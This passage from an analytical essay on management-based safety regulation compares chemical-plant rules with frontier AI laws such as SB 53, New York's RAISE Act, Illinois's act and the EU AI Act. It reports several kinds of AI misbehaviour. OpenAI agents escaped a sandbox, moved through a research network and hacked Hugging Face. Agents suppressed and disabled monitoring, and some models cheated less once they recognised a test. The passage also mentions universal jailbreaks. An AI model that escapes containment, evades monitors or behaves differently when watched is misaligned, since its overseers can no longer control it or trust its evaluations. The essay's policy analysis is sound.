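| Years of data | Disasters expected without the rule | Most disasters that would count as evidence of an effect | Chance of detecting a rule that prevents half | Chance of detecting a rule that prevents a fifth |
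|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 44% | 10% |
| 10 | 20 | 12 | 79% | 19% |
| 15 | 30 | 20 | 92% | 24% |

A researcher would need about 70 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the weaker rule's effect. By then, the industry would be very different from the one the government first regulated.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if the researcher knew that the old rate was exactly two a year. In practice, the researcher has to estimate it from earlier data. If the researcher compares the five years before the rule with the five years after, the chance of detecting the stronger rule's effect falls from 44% to about 27%.

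A failed significance test is easy to misread as evidence that a rule does not work. Suppose seven disasters happen in the five years after the rule, and the result is not statistically significant. The probability of exactly seven is 9.0% if the rule does nothing and 10.4% if it prevents half of all disasters, so the result hardly favours either explanation.

New Jersey requires chemical sites to consider inherently safer technology, such as replacing a dangerous chemical or keeping less of it. In 2019, the EPA compared accident rates there with national rates, found them no lower, and used this as a reason to drop a similar federal requirement. Three years later, it decided that the comparison could not support any meaningful conclusion, because New Jersey had only zero to two accidents a year in the relevant industries. The second judgement was better. If the rule halved an accident rate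 that would otherwise have been one a year, five years of data would have a 29% chance of showing the effect.

The same problem affects other industries that handle large hazards. American pipeline operators must run integrity management programmes, in which they look for defects in their own lines and decide which to repair first. The federal pipeline agency commissioned the Transportation Research Board study partly because it had to defend this approach to Congress and accident investigators whenever a pipeline failed. According to the study's preface, trends in incident reports may not show whether such rules are suitable when the main aim is to prevent catastrophes. For offshore oil regulators in the North Sea or the Gulf of Mexico, a few years without a major accident, or a single blowout, would likewise be weak evidence about whether their rules work.

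Researchers can get better evidence by pooling data from many countries or by studying smaller accidents, which happen more often. Pooling again requires finding countries that would have followed the same trend without the rules. Smaller accidents are useful only if they have the same causes as large ones, and the injury figures show that researchers can't assume this.

### The rules in 2026

The federal government has changed PSM very little since 1992. OSHA's *Supporting Statement for the Information Collection Requirements* (2026) still describes it as emphasising documented management controls instead of specific engineering requirements. President Obama ordered a review in 2013. According to OSHA's *Process Safety Management Rulemaking*, the agency asked for information that December, convened a small-business panel in 2016 and held a public meeting in 2022. *OSHA Regulatory Agenda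 2026*, by the law firm Orr & Reno, lists the revision among the agency's long-term actions, meaning OSHA expects to take no new step within 12 months.

The EPA added requirements to the RMP in 2017, removed most of the new accident-prevention ones in 2019, and added a larger set in 2024. The 2024 rule requires outside audits after an accident. It also requires refineries and chemical plants to study safer technologies, and some of them must adopt at least one safeguard that they find practicable. In February 2026, the EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed to undo much of this. Existing plants would no longer have to do the technology studies, and outside audits would either disappear or apply only after two accidents in five years. The agency estimates that industry would save about $235 million to $240 million a year. The comment period has closed, and in August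 the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026).

EPA argues that the older rules were already working. Reported accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The number of registered sites fell too, from 12,396 to 11,510, so the accident rate dropped by

1 − (81 ÷ 11,510) ÷ (147 ÷ 12,396) = 41%.

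This is a large improvement, and with this many accidents it is unlikely to be just luck. But the counts don't show that the RMP caused the improvement, because the basic programme was in force throughout and there is no unregulated group for comparison. The agency also reports the same two counts both for all registered sites and for only those under the strictest tier of requirements, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

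The trend in harm may be different. The Society of Environmental Journalists' news digest *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) reports that accidental releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50% in recent years. Both claims could be true, because the EPA's total also includes accidents that hurt nobody and ends in 2023. If they are, the total number of accidents has been a poor guide to the number that injured or killed people.

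The proposal's main argument against the 2024 requirements is that no specific data show that they have reduced accidents or would do so. It is unfair to expect evidence that they have already reduced accidents, since sites do not have to comply with most of the new provisions until May 2027. Asking for data showing that they would reduce accidents is reasonable in principle, because the requirements are expensive and their supporters relied heavily on case studies and expert judgement. But few rules against rare disasters could meet that standard, and the agency does not apply it to the older rules, which it calls effective based on a before-and-after comparison.

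EPA also points out that most of the plants facing the toughest 2024 requirements have no accidents. It counted 184 accidents at such sites between 2019 and 2023 and, dividing by the 662 sites, estimated that 72% had none. It concludes that the requirements would burden plants that are already managing their risks well. But 184 accidents among 662 sites is 0.28 per site. If every site were equally dangerous, the chance that any one of them would have a clean record for five years is

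e^(−0.28) = 76%.

Chance alone could therefore explain a figure like the agency's. Some plants are safer than others, and the EPA is right that a past accident is one of the best predictors of another. But five years without an accident is weak evidence that a plant is one of the safer ones.

The agency's cost comparison has a related weakness, because it uses an average that depends on very few accidents. Accidents at the sites that would have to adopt new safeguards cost an average of $278 million a year between 2014 and 2023, and the safeguards would cost about $169 million a year. The safeguards would have to prevent about 60% of the damage to pay for themselves, or 75% if we include the cost of the studies that come first, which is a lot to expect of any safety rule. Six refineries accounted for 89% of the cost of accidents at the 43 that use hydrofluoric acid, a highly toxic chemical,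 in one refining process. One catastrophic release near a city could cost more than all the other accidents in the decade combined, and a ten-year average that doesn't include one leaves out the harm that the rule most needs to prevent.

Investigating an accident can establish things that the counts cannot, such as which safeguards failed, whether a rule required them, and whether the company had already found the problem and left it unfixed. The Chemical Safety Board, a small federal agency, investigates individual accidents to find their causes, and the EPA drew on its views when it wrote the 2024 requirements. *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had moved to eliminate the board before a chemical storage tank failed in Longview, Washington, on May 26, 2026, and killed 11 people. One accident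 cannot show whether PSM or the RMP works, and this one is relevant to them only if they covered the tank.

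## What AI laws require of developers' internal safety procedures

Like the chemical rules, the main AI safety laws passed so far require a company to study how its technology could cause a catastrophe, write down how it will prevent one, and follow what it has written. The central document is the frontier safety framework, which describes how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Developers began publishing these frameworks voluntarily, and legislators then made them compulsory.

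As of December 2026, California's law and the European Union's rules for general-purpose models are in force. New York's law and parts of Illinois's law take effect in January 2027.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

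Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model might help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control.

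The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it responds if so, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The law leaves the substance of these procedures to the developer. For example, the framework must describe the developer's approach to outside assessment, but the law does not require the developer to hire an outside assessor. It also does not set a level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model.

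SB 53 is stronger than the Massachusetts toxics act, which lets a company ignore its own plan, because it requires developers to follow their frameworks. But a developer can change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore legally drop an inconvenient commitment if it changes the framework before violating it.

When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months, which the state keeps confidential. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

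Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger. Late amendments narrowed the definition of an incident by limiting some types to those that cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

The $1 million maximum applies to each violation, and a developer's failure to follow its own framework is a violation under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover, and a much smaller share for the largest developers.

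*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the means to check their claims. So far, the law relies much more on trust than on verification. It provides for no routine inspections, so the state depends on what developers report, what employees disclose and what the attorney general can obtain in an investigation.

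### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

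The act still differs from SB 53 in two useful ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The amended act also gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could eventually specify what an adequate framework contains. SB 53 gives no California agency comparable power.

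Illinois went further in July 2026, when it became the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Some of the law's duties begin in January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The penalties match New York's.

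The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final act, requires the auditor to have technical expertise in frontier models and access to unredacted documents, although it lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

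Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did when auditors understated their emissions.

Illinois requires an independent auditor to check whether the developer follows the law, including its own framework. The auditor does not have to decide whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe. The meat rule calls the first task verification and the second validation.

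### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" uses of AI. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold is higher (DLA Piper, 2025), at 10^26 operations.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Developers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, also commit to a written safety framework, which Article 55 does not require. They can follow the code to show that they are meeting the Act's requirements. Companies that do not sign must show compliance another way.

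A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice commits to writing a safety framework and following it. It must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and must not proceed with a model whose risks exceed that level. It must also have independent outsiders evaluate its models, with exceptions, such as when it cannot find qualified ones. It sends its framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office, but has to publish summaries only where the public needs them to assess or reduce the risk. It must report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm.

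Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million.

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, adopt measures against them, test the system against metrics chosen beforehand, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. This is close to a pure example of management-based regulation, but there is no evidence yet on whether it works because it does not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital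 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Which requirements are management-based

| Law | Plan | Publication | Outside check | Incident deadline | Required result | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework, which the developer must follow | Framework and model reports | None required | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | None | $1 million per violation |
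| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | None required | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois act, framework and audit from January 2028 | As in California | As in California, plus the redacted audit report | Annual compliance audit | 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU general-purpose model rules | Risk assessment and mitigation under the Act; a framework under the code | Summaries where needed | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days under the code | Risk within limits the developer sets, under the code | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
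| EU Article 9, from December 2027 | Continuous risk management process | None | For some products, under other articles | Usually 15 days, under another article | Remaining risk that the provider judges acceptable | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

All five depend mainly on the developer's own analysis and procedures. None has an equivalent of the *Salmonella* limit, which the government set and inspectors checked by testing. The European rules come closest because they require the remaining risk to be acceptable, but the company decides what is acceptable.

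Several parts of these laws are not management-based. The ban on misleading statements regulates what a company tells the public, regardless of how it manages risk. Incident reports inform the government about outcomes but don't limit those outcomes. The duty to publish lets outsiders compare a developer's promises with its conduct, and it may put pressure on managers, as public reporting may have done under the toxics laws. The compute thresholds determine which companies the laws cover, but they can miss dangerous models if developers learn to train them with less computing power. To address this, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year.

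The proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law, would give the government a more direct role. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major ones as of December 4: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would let the government block a dangerous model, and the MONITOR Act would also require government approval before a developer released an advanced one.

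### What the frameworks commit developers to

The largest study of the frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the 12 documents that companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. It used 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to assess each company's plans for identifying, analysing and treating risks and for assigning responsibility.

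The frameworks scored poorly. Stelling and colleagues, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. More seriously, they found many commitments so vague that a reader could not predict what the company would do or tell afterwards whether it had complied.

The study assesses only what companies' frameworks say. It doesn't measure whether companies follow them or whether they reduce harm, and a company may ignore an excellent framework or have careful engineers despite a poor one. The scores also predate SB 53, so they describe frameworks written when no law required companies to keep their commitments. But vagueness matters more now that such a law exists, because the attorney general will struggle to prove that a developer has broken a commitment if nobody can tell whether it has.

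Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models crossed certain danger thresholds, according to the latest AI Safety Index, as reported in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The index, which rates nine leading developers, is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

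Coglianese and Lazer's model would predict this retreat once breaking a plan carries a penalty, but the index cannot show that the law caused it. Competition between developers could also explain it, and a company might drop a promise because it has learned that the danger threshold was in the wrong place. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification for such changes, which outsiders can then judge.

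### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI was the first developer publicly accused of breaking its framework under SB 53, about a month after the law took effect. In February 2026, the company released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework, meaning that it might help someone do serious damage.

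Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put special safeguards in place before the release. The framework called for these safeguards to stop models in that category from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had completed its full testing process and had not shown that ability. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find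 them ambiguous.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led international rankings for completing tasks without help, so the company could not be sure that the new model lacked long-range autonomy.

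OpenAI followed its framework if its own reading is right, but broke both the framework and the law if the Midas Project's is. Either way, OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, and ran the tests that determined whether it applied. A meat plant also writes its own plan, but an inspector can check a cooking temperature with a thermometer. OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by amending the framework before the release, which SB 53 allows.

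The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. The models were in a sandbox, a closed environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages.

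According to KQED, the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved between machines in OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own experiment.

SB 53 requires developers to address this kind of failure in their frameworks, which must cover the risk that a model will circumvent oversight during internal use. Yet the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

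KQED attributes the gap partly to an exclusion for safety tests, but the legal text suggests a simpler explanation. The law recognises four types of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
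- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

The intrusion injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage, which rules out the first three types. Only the fourth type has an exclusion for tests, and it covers only those designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not apply. Whether the fourth type applied therefore depends on whether the models deceived OpenAI and how much this increased the risk of catastrophe, and a developer could easily argue either point in its own favour.

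The European code defines reportable incidents more broadly. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, even if it injures nobody.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped the test environment, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that its experiments were under strict control.

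These are the most direct claims so far that a developer did not follow its own written procedures, but no court has tested them yet. The term "internal policies" also covers more than the published framework, so proof that OpenAI broke some of its policies would not necessarily show that it broke the framework.

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. But the unfair competition law prohibits unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could still become relevant. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is using that law to seek $2,500 for each violation by each defendant and any profits from the alleged violations. It is also using the law to seek an order to change how OpenAI works, which could matter more than the fines.

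OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

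The investigation has already produced information missing from OpenAI's public documents. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta accuses the company of withholding details of the rest. The complaint describes OpenAI's answers to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", as quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

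The figure of 80 depends on how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as losing control, so it does not show how safe the company is compared with its competitors. A developer that monitors its agents poorly would record fewer incidents. KQED reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures, but others may have had failures they did not disclose.

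In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is closer to SB 53's fourth type of incident than the Hugging Face intrusion is, because it concerns monitoring and happened in ordinary internal use. The public cannot find out whether OpenAI reported it to the Office of Emergency Services as a critical safety incident, because the law exempts those reports from public records requests.

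From January 1, 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. Even a complete summary could leave out most of OpenAI's 80 incidents, because developers do not have to report a loss of control that injures nobody unless it meets the law's other tests.

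## Whether the evidence carries over to AI

Coglianese, who helped set out the theory of management-based regulation in 2003, now recommends it for AI. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules. To write a fixed rule, a regulator must know in advance what can go wrong and which design or result would prevent it. But people use the same language model for research, coding and drafting, and developers keep changing their models. A fixed rule can also fail to prevent the harm it was written for. If the government banned algorithms from using race as a variable, an algorithm could still discriminate by zip code, and the ban might stop its developer from finding the discrimination.

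Coglianese and Crum instead want management-based rules, which they call a "leash" because people at the firm must watch the system throughout its development and use. Specific rules could still cover well-understood problems. For example, a regulation could require a chatbot to give crisis-line details to anyone who asks how to harm themselves.

The argument from variety is stronger for AI as a whole than for frontier models. Coglianese and Crum's main examples are a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, social media feeds that showed a teenager material about suicide, and classification software that treats groups unfairly. Laws on frontier models cover a few companies and a short list of catastrophes, so a regulator could more easily prescribe some measures, such as ways to protect a model's weights from theft. The argument from change, however, applies fully to frontier models.

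### Two studies for a broad claim

Coglianese and Crum cite only Bennear's study of pollution planning and Minor and Parrett's study of juice as evidence that management-based rules reduce harm. They add that good results are "never guaranteed".

Two favourable studies can show that management-based rules sometimes work, which is roughly what Coglianese and Crum claim, but they are a weak basis for predicting what the rules will do for AI. The plants Bennear studied had to publish progress reports as well as plan, and they probably made mostly low-cost changes. AI developers might also find cheap improvements if a law makes them look, but we can't infer from this whether they would delay a profitable model. Juice processors had to use a treatment that works, and AI developers have no equivalent treatment.

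Coglianese and Crum mention that the approach is also used to prevent accidents, but they do not discuss the results, which are much less clear at chemical sites. Coglianese was more cautious in an earlier essay in The Regulatory Review, *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. He acknowledged that the evidence on long-term effects is weaker, and that firms may take their duties seriously at first but later just fill in forms.

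The variety of AI systems also makes it harder to apply evidence from other industries. If AI systems differ so much that no single rule suits them all, a result from one system is a poor guide to another, and a result from a juice plant is an even poorer guide. Whether an earlier finding applies to AI depends on whether AI shares the features that produced it.

### A procedure known to work

The juice result depends on pasteurisation, which reliably kills known microbes. AI developers rely mainly on safeguards and evaluations, and neither has been shown to be as reliable.

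Safeguards include the training and filters meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found a "universal jailbreak" in every system it tested. These techniques defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. AISI's experts now take longer to find them for some models and some kinds of request, so safeguards are improving. But protection still varies between companies, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

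Developers try to make up for weak safeguards by using several at once. If five layers each stopped 90% of attacks and failed independently, the share of attacks that got through would be

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000, which matches the reduction in bacteria that the juice rule demands. But an attacker who finds a wording that fools one filter may fool the next one with it too. Bacteria do not look for ways around a pasteuriser.

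The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, concluded that evidence on whether developers' risk management works is limited. It also concluded that evaluations before release, which test what models can do or how they behave, do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. One reason is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI says that this awareness has already influenced the results of some evaluations of models' behaviour.

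The direction of the error varies. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), published by OpenAI, studied how AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference unless it was also told what the test was for. Correct and incorrect explanations of the test's purpose moved its performance in opposite directions.

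A small experiment on a newer model found the opposite bias. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line was added saying the environment was part of a test of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. If the result holds up, an inspector who announces a test might see only about a fifth of the cheating that happens otherwise.

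A regulator cannot correct for errors in a test by adding a fixed safety margin to the score, because the test can make a model look either better or worse than it is.

The frameworks do little to fill this gap. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI's framework 50% for its evidence that safeguards against misaligned models would be good enough. The framework lists only "potential" ways to check those safeguards, and lists none for its highest level of risk.

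### An outcome the regulator can measure

Chicken got cleaner after the government began ranking plants by *Salmonella* results, and auditors in Gujarat became more honest when other people could repeat their measurements. Both improvements depend on an outcome that an outsider can measure.

Regulators can test the results of a few AI systems. Coglianese and Crum note that a car's AI-assisted brakes can be given the same test as any other brakes. For most AI, though, Coglianese doubts that regulators can define the result they want clearly enough to monitor it. Developers and standards bodies agree that AI should be "safe", but a regulator would have to decide how safe is safe enough and find a test that shows whether a system meets that standard.

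Existing safety scores are poorly suited to such a limit. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that switching otherwise identical questions from open-ended to multiple-choice shifted a model's measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. It also estimated how reliably a combined score from four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) distinguishes safer models from less safe ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, so the combined score could be anywhere from useless to fairly good. These benchmarks covered relatively well-understood problems such as bias and flattery, and tests for catastrophic risks may well be less reliable.

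The scores are also a poor measure of how much harm a failure would do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass-or-fail rate and ignore severity. A model that gives a rude answer in 2% of tests would then look worse than one that gives useful advice on making a nerve agent in 1%. Meat regulators make the same mistake when they count every chicken with *Salmonella* equally.

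### Feedback

Chicken plants began to improve in 2006, when inspectors started sending them each result as soon as it was ready. AI developers get even faster feedback on ordinary failures, because they can see what their models do in use.

Some of the best available evidence that an AI safety procedure can work comes from OpenAI. After a model built for long tasks misbehaved inside the company, OpenAI paused its internal use and turned the observed failures into tests. It found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. However, OpenAI was judging its own work, and it changed its training and monitoring at the same time.

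Developers can also use past conversations to predict how a new model will behave. The method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* starts with real conversations from a recent model, removes identifying details and simulates the new model's release. Because the test is more like real use, the new model is less likely to identify it as a test.

Regulators get much less of this feedback. As OpenAI acknowledges, laboratories usually cannot share private conversations with outside evaluators, so often only the company that built a model has the best evidence about it. AI therefore meets this condition only for developers, and no one gets frequent feedback about catastrophes.

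### Few developers to compare

Bennear had data on 31,000 plants, and the study of *Salmonella* disclosure followed 169. With so many plants, differences between individual managers tend to average out.

Frontier AI does not meet this condition. Only 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and they differ in size, products and country. Most offer the same models in many places, so a California law may change what a developer does everywhere. That could be good for safety, but it leaves researchers without an unregulated group for comparison.

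The effect of regulation is easier to measure for the high-risk uses of AI that Europe will regulate, such as software for screening job applicants. These have many more providers, and some of their harms are common enough to count.

### Inspectors who can judge a plan

Inspectors found far more faults at meat plants and refineries when they had more skill or more time, which suggests that a plan has little effect unless someone examines it properly. Coglianese and Crum likewise warn that, without continuing oversight, firms will write plans merely to satisfy the law.

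Britain has some of the necessary skill. AISI has recruited leading technical staff despite paying less than private companies, and it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. It relies on developers' goodwill, so a company unhappy with its findings could refuse to cooperate next time. By contrast, California's attorney general can sue a developer, but the state's law provides no routine inspections.

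Even a skilled inspector with full legal powers would have no agreed way to judge the most important part of a developer's plan, the decision that a model's remaining risk is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for checking that decision before release. Publishing the criteria that evaluators use would let others criticise and improve them, but according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, the White House has chosen not to release its framework for evaluating frontier models.

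### A hazard that changes within months

Pasteurisation keeps working because the bacteria in juice change slowly. OSHA can let chemical plants go five years between hazard analyses because a plant usually runs the same process for a long time, and the rule requires a separate review when something changes.

AI fails this condition more clearly than any other. UK AISI reports that the length of the hacking tasks that frontier models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and that the pace has increased. If it doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between one annual audit and the next:

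2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

A safeguard that an auditor found adequate in January could be protecting a very different model by December.

Findings about AI safety can also become outdated. peralice reported that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously being tested, but four days later a new model behaved differently. A developer therefore needs to repeat its safety tests whenever it changes the model or gives it new tools, much as meat plants must reassess their plans after a change. Validation costs more for AI than for juice because developers have to keep repeating it.

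### Frequent harms and rare catastrophes

How much these conditions matter depends on the harm. Chatbots give bad medical advice and users get past safeguards often enough that a regulator could learn within a year or two whether a rule reduced either problem. The Californian workplace study, in which injuries fell after inspectors cited employers for neglecting specific tasks, is a reasonable but imperfect guide to how rules might affect such harms.

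The chemical rules are the closer comparison for an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI, and researchers still cannot tell how many disasters those rules have prevented. Counting AI catastrophes would be no more informative, and society could not accept the catastrophes needed to collect the data.

AI does have one advantage over chemical plants, which is that researchers can test a model thousands of times without blowing anything up. Suppose a regulator wants to show that fewer than one attempt in 100,000 gets past a safeguard. If the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, the chance of 300,000 attempts without a success would be

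(1 − 1/100,000)^300,000 = 5%.

A safeguard that withstood 300,000 attempts would therefore meet the target with 95% confidence. Software could run that many attempts, whereas no one could test a refinery for explosions that many times. But the calculation applies only to attacks like those tested, and a determined attacker will look for a method that the testers did not try.

Near misses are another possible source of evidence. Hiscott and colleagues describe how agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Such incidents are serious and have happened often enough to study, but nobody knows whether a developer with fewer of them is less likely to cause a catastrophe. Among chemical sites with similar hazards, a low injury rate did not predict fewer serious accidents. A developer could likewise greatly reduce common failures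 without reducing its worst risk.

### What to require when nobody knows what works

Coglianese and Crum say that when harms are varied or hard to define, management-based regulation may often be the only practical option. Delay is also dangerous because governments may get conclusive evidence only after the chance to use it has passed, according to the panel's warning reported in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

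This is a good reason to require safety procedures. They may work even though nobody has proved it, and many developers already write frameworks, so the extra cost may be small compared with the possible harm. But the argument shows only that the alternatives are worse, and it does not apply to risks for which a regulator can already write a sensible specific rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work. Legislators can reduce that danger by setting a date to review the law.

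A regulator must then decide what its few experts should check, and here the evidence supports being selective. Suppose that checking raises the share of developers who follow a procedure from 60% to 90%, and that the procedure, if it works, halves the harm from each developer who follows it. The expected reduction in harm from checking is

chance that the procedure works × 0.30 × 50%.

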